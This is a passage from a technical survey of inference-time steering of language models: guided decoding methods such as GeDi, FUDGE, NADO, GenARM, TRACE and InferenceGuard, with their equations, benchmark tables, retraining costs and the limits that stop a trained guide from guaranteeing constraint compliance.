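| GPT-2 Large | None | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | β = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | β = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | None | 21.5% | 10.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | β = 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | β = 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

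On GPT-2, the method removed more toxicity than DExperts and reduced fluency much less. It worked less well on LLaMA, possibly because LLaMA splits text into different tokens than the ones the guide was trained on.

### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues train the guide to estimate a *value*, V(prefix), which is the average reward that the base model would earn by continuing freely. Their rule is

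steered probability of w ∝ p(w | prefix) · exp(λ · V(prefix + w))

where λ sets the strength. They derive it by maximising reward minus penalty for one token at a time, assuming that the unsteered base model writes everything afterwards. The result differs from q\*, which requires the average of the exponential rather than the exponential of the average. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 2, and another leads to 0 or 4 with equal chance. Both have a value of 2, so the rule treats them alike. With β = 1, q\* would favour the riskier token by a factor of nearly four.

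If the reward is 1 for complying texts and 0 for the rest, the value is the probability of satisfying the constraint. But the guide then multiplies the probability of a token that can only lead to failure by exp(0), which is 1, instead of by 0. In the earlier two-word example, λ = 8 gives the first words almost exactly their ideal probabilities, but about 1 text in 200 still violates the constraint, even with perfect values.

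The guide can learn from the rewards of finished texts, as FUDGE's does, or by a method called CD-Q. In CD-Q, the training target for a finished text is its actual reward. For an unfinished text, the target is the average of the guide's own scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q therefore uses the consistency equation, which is an extra penalty in NADO, as its main training signal.

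Mudgal and colleagues steered the smallest PaLM 2 towards helpful and harmless replies and used the much larger PaLM 2-L to judge the results. Token-by-token steering brought little improvement. The guides were also weak at ranking finished answers. In 63% of cases they picked the answer that people preferred, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

Steering worked much better in blocks. The base model writes several possible continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest score, then repeats the process. Blockwise steering still did not match *best-of-N*, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, but it needs less computation. When the goal was simply long replies, six candidates per block did about as well as 50 complete answers.

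### Why a score for whole answers may mean nothing halfway through

ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, skips the special training and applies an ordinary reward model, trained only on complete answers, to every prefix. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model may give prefixes arbitrary scores.

The reason lies in the training loss. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it is

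−log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in rewards into the probability that a person prefers A. Unfinished answers do not appear in the formula. A model could therefore give good answers 3, bad answers −1 and every unfinished answer 0, and its loss would be as low as that of a model that recognises a good answer from its opening words. As a guide, it would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged until the last token, when it is too late to matter.

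Real networks probably don't behave exactly this way, because what they learn about complete answers partly carries over to prefixes. But the training doesn't make a prefix's score a prediction of the complete answer's score. For example, an answer that restates a dangerous request before refusing it may score badly halfway through.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both answers in a pair to the same length and keeps their labels. With enough data, the scores of two prefixes give the probability that people prefer an answer starting with the first to an answer starting with the second.

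This gives prefix scores a clear meaning, but they describe the answers in the preference data rather than those the base model would write. Meng and colleagues criticised FUDGE for the same mismatch. Rashid and colleagues also prove that PARGS does not reproduce the distribution that RLHF aims for. Its token probabilities are ratios between the optimal distributions for two different text lengths, so the intermediate scores do not cancel as they do in exact steering.

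GPT-4 compared PARGS with other methods on three tasks. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that PARGS won and lost; the rest were ties. DPO fine-tunes the language model directly on preference pairs.

| PARGS against | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | Varied instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 73–27 | 49–40 | 42–35 |
| Controlled Decoding, FUDGE version | 75–25 | 52–40 | 53–34 |
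| Best of 10 | 55–45 | 36–53 | 29–52 |
| DPO | 59–40 | 27–59 | 65–28 |

Training on prefixes helped most with summaries. In dialogue, the gain over ARGS is doubtful, because PARGS averaged −0.88 and ARGS −0.97 under a separate reward model, with standard errors of about 0.19. Choosing the best of ten complete answers beat PARGS with both 7-billion-parameter base models.

### GenARM

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward out of token scores from the start. The guide is a small language model G, and the reward of an answer is the log-probability that G gives it:

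r(answer) = Σ log G(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Training raises this total for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The exponential of a log-probability is the probability itself, so the steering rule becomes

steered probability of w ∝ p(w | prefix) · G(w | prefix)^β

This has the same form as DExperts without the anti-expert, and one run of each model scores the whole vocabulary.

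The training loss is still computed only on complete answers, but G's next-token probabilities must sum to one at every step. Rashid and colleagues' theorem relies on prefix scores being free to vary, and here they are not, because the probabilities of complete answers determine the probability of every prefix. Xu and colleagues prove that this format can express any preference an ordinary reward model can, because converting a reward into log-probabilities only subtracts a constant for each prompt, which leaves comparisons between answers unchanged. However, the proof concerns complete answers. The decoding program rescales probabilities after every token without accounting for later tokens, so it does not sample exactly from q\*.

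With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model and GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM's results on 300 prompts were:

| GenARM against | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 26.4% |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DPO | 48.0% | 45.1% |

Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens before scoring it. Generating 128 tokens took 131 seconds with Transfer-Q and 7 with GenARM. GenARM roughly matched DPO without changing the base model.

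A small guide could also steer a much larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of 805 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter guide closed more than 70% of the win-rate gap between the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 and its DPO-trained version. ARGS often produced gibberish in longer answers.

Xu and colleagues also trained separate guides for helpfulness and harmlessness, raised each guide's score to an adjustable power, and multiplied the results. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) replace the separate guides with a single model that adapts to the balance a user wants.

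### Work from 2026

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, repeated the comparison on newer base models. An independent reward model scored answers to 100 harmful prompts for safety and 100 general instructions for helpfulness. Higher scores are better:

| Base model and test | No guide | ARGS | Transfer-Q | Guide trained to match the reward at every prefix | Guide trained to match the reward on average |
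|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, safety | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, helpfulness | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, safety | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, helpfulness | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

Both methods that rely on a whole-answer reward model made Qwen3's general answers worse than they were without steering, while guides trained on prefixes improved every score.

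The best guide used a new loss that requires only the average of its scores across an answer to equal the answer's reward. Hu and colleagues found that forcing every prefix's score to match the reward made the scores nearly uniform, so they barely distinguished between tokens. But many different sets of prefix scores have the same average, so the better results show that the scores are useful for steering without showing that they are accurate forecasts.

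Hu and colleagues also found that using the guide only where the base model was uncertain about the next token gave the best balance between quality and computation. These cases made up 20% to 80% of tokens.

*LLMdoctor* (2026) criticises guides whose token scores only imitate a preference between whole answers. It derives a score for each token from variations in the base model's behaviour on preference data, then trains a smaller guide on those scores.

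### Limits on average harm

A single reward lets a very helpful answer make up for being somewhat harmful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. They maximise reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost within a budget. The solution is to steer by

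r(x) − λ · c(x)

where c(x) is the cost and λ works as a price on harm. Raising λ never increases the average cost of the ideal distribution, so a program can find the right price by binary search on a small set of prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues say that this reasoning applies to sampling whole answers, and that the penalty is only a heuristic in token-by-token steering. Best-of-N, which samples whole answers, gave the best results among the methods they tested that leave the base model unchanged. Even when the limit on harm is met, it restricts only the average. If a harmful answer scores 1 and a harmless one 0, a limit of 0.05 allows one harmful answer in twenty.

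### The claim of almost certain safety

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) sets a limit on harmful content for each individual answer. Each answer starts with a budget, and a model deducts from it for harmful content as the text grows. An answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

Their theorem states that if an optimal generation method exists and its average penalty is finite, it stays within the budget with probability one. Otherwise, over-budget answers would have positive probability, which would make the average penalty infinite.

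This guarantee holds only for an ideal method and only relative to the cost model. It requires that an answer within the budget exist and that the cost model can score unfinished text. Costs must also never be negative, so that later text cannot reduce the total cost. The cost model in the experiments produces negative scores, with an average of −2.94 on one set of steered answers, so it does not meet that condition unless the program replaces negative scores with zero.

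InferenceGuard, the program that Ji and colleagues tested, only approximates the ideal method. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and uses a trained guide to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within budget. It samples 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens at a time and tries again if none looks safe. If none looks safe after the last retry, it continues anyway, so the answer can still go over budget.

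The tests used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. An answer counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10 under the same cost model that defined the budget:

| Method | Alpaca, safe | Alpaca, reward | Beaver, safe | Beaver, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best of 200, with the budget rule | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
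| ARGS, steering by cost | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

InferenceGuard greatly improved safety while keeping answers useful, but Alpaca took 71 seconds per answer instead of 1.1. Even then, 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the cost limit, so the theorem does not cover the program as built. The 100% safety rate on Beaver means that the cost model scored no answer above the limit, so a harmful answer that it scored too low would still count as safe. A safety rate can also mean little by itself. With ARGS, 98.4% of answers on Beaver counted as safe, but most were very short and earned almost no reward for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers, to future work.

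## What must be trained again when the constraint changes

How much of a trained guide can be reused for a new task depends on what has changed. The user may want *new values* for the same kind of constraint, such as different keywords, or a *new family* of constraints, such as politeness instead of keywords. The guide may also have to steer a *new base model* because a newer language model has replaced the old one.

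| Design | New values | New family | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | No training if the value is part of the label, as with topics | New labelled texts and a new guide | Guide still runs if both models split text into the same tokens |
| FUDGE | No training if the classifier takes the value as an input | New labelled texts and a new classifier | Classifier still runs if both models split text into the same tokens |
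| NADO | No training if the guide takes the value as an input | New checker, new samples and a new guide | New samples and a new guide |

### New values and new families

Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's topic classifier once, to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text, and used it for all seven topics by changing the list of words. Their rhyme classifier takes the required sound as an input, so they used one classifier for all 154 first lines from Shakespeare. The formality classifier has no such input, so it can be used only for formality.

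NADO's guide also takes the keywords as input. For the tests on reviews and news, Meng and colleagues made their own training sets of keywords by picking words at random from ordinary sentences. This trained the guide on a great variety of keywords, and it could handle new ones without further training.

GeDi can steer text towards some new topics without retraining. Krause and colleagues trained its topic guide on only four labels: "world", "sports", "business" and "science". When they replaced the label with other words at generation time, the guide steered GPT-2 towards space, history, education, cars and climate. They suggest that this works because the network already represents related words in similar ways. Their evidence is sample outputs rather than measured success rates. The new topics worked very well after short, neutral openings such as "In a shocking finding" but less well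 after longer ones, and the researchers tried only single-token topic words.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the rival method GeLaTo in 2023, object that FUDGE and NADO need retraining for different types of constraints. In the 2024 paper on GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, Zhang and colleagues extend the objection to GeDi and add that users must carefully curate training data for each new family of constraints.

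A new family of constraints requires a newly trained guide. A keyword guide can handle new keywords, for example, but not politeness. Only some constraints need curated data. People had to label the comments used to train GeDi's toxicity guide and the sentences used to train FUDGE's formality classifier. For keywords and metre, a short program can label as many of the base model's own texts as computing resources allow, so a new family of this kind needs computer time and a new checker but no human labelling.

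GeLaTo and Ctrl-G avoid retraining because they fit a hidden Markov model to the base model's text without using any constraint. GeLaTo can then enforce any set of keywords, and Ctrl-G can enforce any rule that a finite automaton can express. Neither helps with politeness or toxicity, which can't be written as such a rule.

### A new base model

Yang and Klein write that FUDGE's base model can be "freely swapped out" for another that splits text into tokens the same way. GeDi has the same requirement, because it multiplies two lists of token probabilities entry by entry. A guide that scores whole candidate texts can avoid this requirement by splitting each text again with its own tokenizer. Deng and Raffel's GPT-2 guide steered LLaMA this way, although less effectively than it steered GPT-2.

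A classifier may run with a new base model and still be inaccurate for it. FUDGE's poetry classifiers learned from text generated by GPT-2 Medium, so they would underrate a prefix that a better model would more often complete with a rhyme. In this respect they are fitted to one base model as closely as NADO's guide is. NADO trains its keyword guide on the base model's samples so that the guide matches that model. The guide could also run with another model that uses the same tokens, but it would lose this match.

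Guides trained on outside text depend less on the base model. GeDi's sentiment guide was trained on film reviews rather than GPT-2's output, so its scores may be no worse with a new base model. Guides fitted to one model's output may also lose little accuracy with another, at least if the models are related, since Mudgal and colleagues reused guides across sizes of PaLM 2 with good results.

### Combining guides

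A new constraint is sometimes a combination of old ones. To combine two guides, a program adds the logarithms of their scores to the logarithm of the base probability:

log p(w | prefix) + log P(a | prefix + w) + log P(b | prefix + w)

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. This gives the correct probability of satisfying both constraints if they are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the prefix, learning that the text will satisfy one does not change the chance that it will satisfy the other.

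Suppose a text must contain both "ski" and "lift", and the next word could be "resort" or "company". Texts about the resort mention both words or neither. The company makes either skis or lifts for office buildings, and seldom both:

| Next word | Chance of "ski" | Chance of "lift" | Product | True chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| company | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

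The product is higher for "company", although "resort" is two and a half times as likely to lead to a text with both words. Each guide's prediction for its own keyword is exact, so the error comes entirely from combining them.

Yang and Klein multiplied classifier scores for the three conditions on a couplet and for the words on a topic list, though they concede that the words may not be fully independent. Krause and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores of several GeDi guides only as future work.

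Independence can also fail between a constraint and the base model. GeLaTo normally multiplies the base model's probabilities by a second model's estimate of how likely the keywords are to appear. This is not valid when the base model is already fine-tuned to use the keywords in its prompt, because its probabilities then reflect the same requirement. Zhang and colleagues instead use a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities, and they have to tune the weight.

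Hard constraints written as finite automata need no such assumption. A standard construction merges two automata into one that accepts exactly the texts that both accept, and Zhang and colleagues use it in Ctrl-G to combine keyword constraints.

### Too few examples of success

Retraining is hardest when the base model rarely satisfies the new constraint. Meng and colleagues trained NADO's translation guide on 80,000 samples. If only one text in a thousand complied, the guide would have about 80 compliant texts from which to learn which of a vast number of prefixes lead to compliance. A prefix shared by 1% of the samples would begin 800 texts, and on average fewer than one (0.8) would comply. There is a 45% chance that none would, which would leave the guide with no direct evidence that the prefix can ever work. Collecting 8,000 compliant texts would take about 8 million samples.

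NADO reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling and a warm-up. However, the warm-up starts from example texts that meet the constraint, and these may not exist for an unusual new constraint.

Splitting the constraint into parts can provide more positive examples for training. If it consists of three independent conditions, each met by one text in ten, then about 80 of 80,000 samples meet all three, but about 8,000 meet any given one. FUDGE could therefore learn to write couplets from 10 million texts that contained practically no correct ones. However, this approach assumes that the conditions are independent.

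### TRACE

Weng and colleagues designed TRACE so that a new attribute would need almost no training. Like GeLaTo and Ctrl-G, it uses a hidden Markov model, which moves through a fixed set of hidden states as it writes. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the token and of the next state. TRACE works as follows:

1. Once for each base model, the base model writes 10 million texts, and the program fits a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to them.
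2. For each attribute, the program fits a weight w between 0 and 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. Since the logarithm of the score is a sum, this is called a log-linear classifier.
3. The program works backwards from the end of the text and calculates, for each position and hidden state, the average product of the weights still to come.
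4. For each candidate token during generation, the program calculates how likely each hidden state is and averages the stored values accordingly. It multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens so far, and then by the base model's probability for the candidate.

Write B(t, z) for the stored value at position t in state z. Its value at the end of the text is 1, and the earlier values follow from

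B(t, z) = Σ P(z′ | z) · [ Σ P(x | z′) · w(x) ] · B(t + 1, z′)

where the outer sum runs over the next states z′ and the inner one over the tokens x. This is the backward recursion described earlier, and with only 4,096 states it is fast. The result is exact for the hidden Markov model, which is itself an approximation of the base model.

A two-state model shows how this method accounts for future tokens. Suppose an insult has a weight of 0.1 and every other token has a weight of 1. Insults make up 1% of tokens in a calm state and 30% in an angry state, and the state never changes. With ten tokens to go, the stored values are 0.91 for calm and 0.04 for angry. A next word that leaves a 10% chance of the angry state scores 0.83, and one that leaves a 50% chance scores 0.48, although neither word is an insult.

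### What a new attribute costs with TRACE

Weng and colleagues compare the training time for each new attribute with that of earlier methods. DAPT fine-tunes the base model, and Mix and Match repeatedly revises whole texts:

| Method | Training time per attribute |
|---|---|
| DAPT | 16 hours |
| GeDi | 5 hours |
| DExperts | 3 minutes to 16 hours |
| Mix and Match | 2 hours |
| TRACE | 10 seconds |

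The times for the other methods come from earlier publications, which used different hardware. TRACE's time also excludes the work done once per base model, which for GPT-2 Large was about 18 hours of sampling and 2 hours of fitting on one GPU. With those 20 hours included, GeDi would be quicker for a single attribute, and TRACE would become quicker after about four. A new base model requires repeating the sampling and fitting, although the token weights should carry over to any model with the same vocabulary.

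The time saved is greatest when there are many attributes. Weng and colleagues made GPT-2 Large imitate 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, using about 300 questions and answers for each. Fitting took about three seconds per character, or less than four minutes in total. Training 76 GeDi guides at five hours each would take almost 16 days.

It is less clear how well the imitation worked. TRACE scored higher than a prompt describing the role for the vast majority of characters, but the score was the probability given by the same classifier that had steered the text, which favors TRACE. The prompt was also a weak baseline, because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions. In an example from Google's Gemma 2B, steered to imitate Thor, the answer to a question about freedom mentions Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god", but it reads like an article about mythology rather than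 a reply from Thor.

We would expect this sort of result from a classifier that scores each token independently. It can learn which words a character uses, but it ignores their order, so "He is kind, not stupid" and "He is stupid, not kind" get the same score. Because no weight exceeds 1, the score also never rises as a text grows, and later words can't make up for an earlier bad one. This suits an attribute defined by what is absent, such as non-toxicity, better than one such as a happy ending.

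Weng and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by comparing this classifier with a neural one. On toxicity, its error in matching the reference scores was 0.386, against 0.007 for the neural classifier. On political content, the errors were 0.0064 and 0.0003.

TRACE still reduced toxicity more than GeDi and FUDGE, which Weng and colleagues take as evidence that exact calculation over possible continuations can matter more than a sophisticated classifier. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because TRACE also trains on exaggerated scores. When the reference scorer puts a text's chance of being non-toxic at 20%, TRACE trains on about 0.002% instead, and it raises a 50% chance to 95%. Like GeDi's exponent, this steers the model more strongly than Bayes' rule would.

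TRACE can combine attributes without new training. Steering GPT-2 Large towards text that was both political and non-toxic raised its average score for political content from 0.17 to 0.34 and reduced toxicity as much as the non-toxicity classifier did alone. This was a fairly easy test, because the two attributes were not significantly opposed in the test data.

The hidden Markov model can also solve the problem with "ski" and "lift". If the program multiplies the two classifiers' weights before averaging over future texts, it needs independence only once the whole text is known. A finished text either contains both words or does not, so the averages are the correct 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying two separate averages reintroduces the error. Weng and colleagues describe both procedures, but their experiment appears to have used separate averages, since one version strengthened only the political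 average.

### Language models as untrained guides

Another way to avoid retraining is to describe the constraint in words and let a language model judge it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, built a test called COGNAC in which a model must write about one thing while avoiding another, such as British citizens but no politicians. In their method, CognacGen, GPT-2 guides itself by answering questions about the constraint. To avoid wine, for example, it can do so in three ways:

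- **Yes or no:** The program lets the model finish the word or name it is about to write and asks, "Is pinot noir a type of wine?" If "yes" is more probable than "no", it lowers the logits of those tokens.
- **Likely tokens:** The program asks for examples of wine and penalises the 40 most probable first tokens of the answer.
- **Written examples:** The model writes out a list of wines. The program stores the names as a tree, so that it penalises "noir" only after "pinot".

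The same questions about the topic produce tokens to encourage. Chen and colleagues counted the outputs that stayed on topic and also avoided the forbidden subject, using two databases, WordNet for categories of things and Wikidata for people:

| Method | WordNet | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| CognacGen, yes or no | 28.0% | 22.8% |
| CognacGen, likely tokens | 36.0% | 25.4% |
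| CognacGen, written examples | 36.2% | 35.8% |

CognacGen did much better than fine-tuning, but it still failed nearly two-thirds of the time. Gaps in GPT-2's knowledge caused many of these failures. When CognacGen took its examples from Wikidata instead of GPT-2, its success rate on that test rose from 35.8% to 73.0%.

These versions need no training, but someone has to supply the topic and the forbidden subject separately. CognacGen needed some extra trained parameters to work from a full written instruction, and with them it scored 32.4% and 31.8%. With only a prompt, OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 22.4% and 20.2%, while InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 49.0% and 41.9%. Both OpenAI models were more than 100 times the size of the GPT-2 model that CognacGen steered.

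Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, turned the question around. Instead of asking whether a prefix suits the constraint, they measure how readily a language model would write a description of the constraint after reading the prefix:

R(prefix) = log P(description | prefix) / length of description

For keywords, the description might be "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". At each step, the program adds R, multiplied by a strength setting, to the log-probability of the text and keeps the best few candidates. If "snow" is a required word, this can make "winter" score higher than "summer". Changing the constraint only requires rewriting the description. The researchers also used retrieved documents as descriptions to make answers more factual.

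A language model that has not been trained on unfinished text is not very good at this kind of forecast. Tu and colleagues tested whether models gave a higher score to the better of two texts. Accuracy was high for complete sentences but dropped sharply for prefixes that differed only in their last word. Many of the models got just over 60% of those right, where guessing would get 50%. Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier on prefixes because of this same gap between judging complete text and forecasting from a prefix.

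Even so, the weak signal helped. On CommonGen, coverage of the required keywords rose for all three models tested:

| Base model | Most probable token each time | Steered by description |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 88.7% | 97.6% |

This approach saves training but slows generation, because a large model has to score every candidate at every step. A CommonGen sentence took 4.8 seconds instead of 1.0, and a long answer to a question took 63.2 seconds instead of 10.2.

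## Why a trained guide cannot guarantee compliance

GeDi, FUDGE and NADO do not guarantee that the generated text meets the constraint. Yang and Klein attribute this in FUDGE to errors in the classifier's estimates and the pruning of candidate tokens. Even with an accurate guide and no pruning, generation could stop before the text meets the constraint, and a text that passes the checker might not be what the user wanted.

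*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) argues that for a model that writes well, the probability that a constraint will be met has to be approximated. It would be easy to calculate for a model that chose every token independently, but such a model would write badly.

### Scores that never reach zero

A guide could guarantee compliance even if many of its probabilities were wrong, as long as it gave a score of exactly zero to every token that makes compliance impossible. Neural guides do not produce exact zeros. A classifier usually converts its raw output z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0.02 requires z = −3.9, a score of one in a million requires z = −13.8, and a score of zero would require z to be minus infinity. GeDi calculates its scores from softmax probabilities, which are also always positive.

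Multiplying a positive base probability by a positive score gives a positive result, so without pruning, every text that the base model can write remains possible under steering, including every violating one. A computer may round an extremely small score down to zero, but it will not do so for exactly the violating tokens. GeDi's filter sets some probabilities to zero, but it selects the tokens using the guide's estimates, which can be wrong.

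Fine-tuning has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model, however it was trained, still gives some probability to every text that the original model could write. In their example, someone tries to make a model avoid the word "bad" by sampling many texts, deleting those that contain the word and fine-tuning the model on the rest. The training data then contains no examples of the mistake, so reducing the word's probability substantially would probably take a huge dataset, and the probability would never reach zero.

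### Why rare constraints magnify small errors

In the earlier two-word example, the base model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The last word complies with probability 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B. Suppose that a guide scores both first words perfectly and gives complying last words the correct score of 1, but gives violating last words 0.02 instead of 0:

| First word | Share of texts | Weight of complying last words | Weight of violating last words | Violations |
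|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.3% | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 | 66% |
| B | 84.7% | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 2% |
| All texts | 100% | | | 11.8% |

The error is the same after both first words, but it causes far more violations after A. Violating words after A start out 99 times as probable as complying ones, so dividing their weight by 50 still leaves them about twice as probable. Texts that begin with A make up less than a sixth of the output but account for 86% of the violations.

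Steering the first word well reduces violations. If the guide had left the first word's probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, 60% of texts would violate the constraint. A guide can therefore compensate for weak control at the end of a text by steering early words away from prefixes that make the constraint hard to meet, but only if easier prefixes exist.

The next table gives the share of violations after a single prefix. It depends on how often the base model would comply from there and on the score that violating last words receive:

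| Base model complies | Score of 0.02 | Score of 0.001 | Score of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% of the time | 66% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% of the time | 99.5% | 91% | 9.1% |

To keep violations at a given level, the guide's score for violating words has to shrink roughly in proportion to the base model's compliance rate. A guide that works well for a constraint the base model often meets may therefore be almost useless for one it rarely meets, even if its errors are no larger.

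Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for guides in general, even having every score within a small fixed amount of the true value may not be enough for any efficient algorithm to sample well. For example, if the true satisfaction probability is 0.0001, an error of 0.001 can make the guide's score eleven times the true value.

### What stronger guidance costs

The simplest remedy is to steer harder by raising the guide's scores to a power, as GeDi does. In the two-word example, this has the following effect:

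| Exponent | Violations | Texts that begin with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.007% |
| Target distribution | 0 | 15.3% |

Squaring the scores removes nearly all violations. It also removes nearly all texts that begin with A, although such texts should make up 15.3% of the output. The guide's low score for A was correct, because few of its continuations comply, but its score of 0.02 for last words that violate the constraint was an error. Squaring reduces both scores, so it improves compliance but distorts the output. No finite exponent reduces the violations to exactly zero.

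The benefit of an exponent also depends on the guide ranking tokens correctly. If a guide gives a violating token 0.7 and a complying one 0.6, the formula without an exponent favours the violating token by a factor of 1.17. GeDi's exponent of 30 raises that factor to about 100.

Rohatgi and colleagues' test with balanced brackets provides measurements of this trade-off. Plain reweighting with the guide, which was right 58.0% of the time, produced 132 different correct completions. The researchers also tried a more forceful method, which draws several candidate tokens from the base model at each step and keeps the one with the highest score:

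| Candidates per token | Correct completions | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.1% | 109 |
| 4 | 86.8% | 79 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 18 |
| 16 | 96.4% | 3 |
| 32 | 92.6% | 1 |

With eight candidates, almost every completion was correct, but variety had dropped sharply. With 32, the program found only one correct completion and made more mistakes than with eight. A likely reason is that with more candidates, the program almost always picks the token the guide scores highest, even when the guide is wrong.

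Always choosing the highest-scoring token can fail even when every score is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case that shows this. In their construction, with a base model that writes 20 random bits, a text that begins with 1 gets a final score of about 0.002. A text that begins with 0 gets a score of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average final score is about 0.002 after an opening 1 and 0.001 after an opening 0, so a program that always takes the higher-scoring token begins with 1 and gets a final score of about 0.002. Exact steering begins with 0 a third of the time, then writes the ten zeros and gets a final score of 1.

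### Pruning away every complying token

Pruning sets probabilities to exactly zero, but it uses the base model's ranking and ignores the constraint. When it removes the only usable word, FUDGE is left with 200 candidates that all lead to failure. A good classifier gives each of them a score close to zero, but the program multiplies these scores by the base model's probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one. Only the ratios between scores affect the result, so if every candidate scores 0.0001, the program picks a token as it would without the guide.

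Rohatgi and colleagues met a version of this problem when they prompted a small Qwen2.5 model to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Without steering, the model succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Their program drew 32 candidate tokens at a time and rejected any that contained an "e". If none of the 32 was usable, one version of the program drew 32 more. After some prefixes, the base model puts almost all its probability on tokens with an "e", and one 16-token text took 148,251 steps.

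That program at least detected that it had no usable candidate, because a simple rule gave the forbidden tokens a score of exactly zero. A program with a trained guide would have chosen one of the 32 and continued.

### Stopping before the text complies

Ordinary masking can fail when a text reaches its length limit before it is complete. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a program writing JSON, a common format for structured data, keeps opening braces until it has no room left to close them. Generating 16 texts in parallel instead of 4, and regularly replacing weak ones with copies of stronger ones, reduced the share of invalid JSON only from 4.7% to 4.6%.

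A trained guide can run into the limit for a different reason, which is that its scores are forecasts for texts of the length it saw in training. For example, a guide trained on 100-token texts may give a prefix a high score because the required keyword usually appears around the 70th token, even though the program stops after 50.

Texts can also end too early when there is no length limit, because the end token is a candidate at every step. Suppose a keyword would naturally appear after 50 tokens, and the guide scores the end token so low that steering leaves only a 0.1% chance of ending the text at each step before then. About 4.9% of texts will still end without the keyword, because the small chances add up over 50 steps.

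### Passing the checker without meeting the request

One of the stories without an "e" begins with a woman who "wants to buy two hamburgars". The misspelling passes the checker, which tests only for the forbidden letter, but a person who asked for such a story would presumably also want real words.

The gap is harder to see when the checker is itself a classifier. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues wanted stories with a sad opening to end happily, and they counted an ending as happy if an emotion classifier gave the last sentence a "joy" probability above 0.98. GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories, achieved this about 0.5% of the time. Even a method whose stories always passed this check would guarantee only a score above 0.98, because a sentence can contain cheerful words without resolving anything in the plot.

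Even exact steering reproduces the checker's mistakes, and stronger steering may make them more common because it favours texts that the checker wrongly scores highly.

### The impossibility theorem

More training can improve a guide's estimates, but Kim and colleagues prove that for some base models and constraints, no efficient token-by-token model can match the target distribution exactly unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists believe is false. Here, "quickly" and "efficient" mean that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text.

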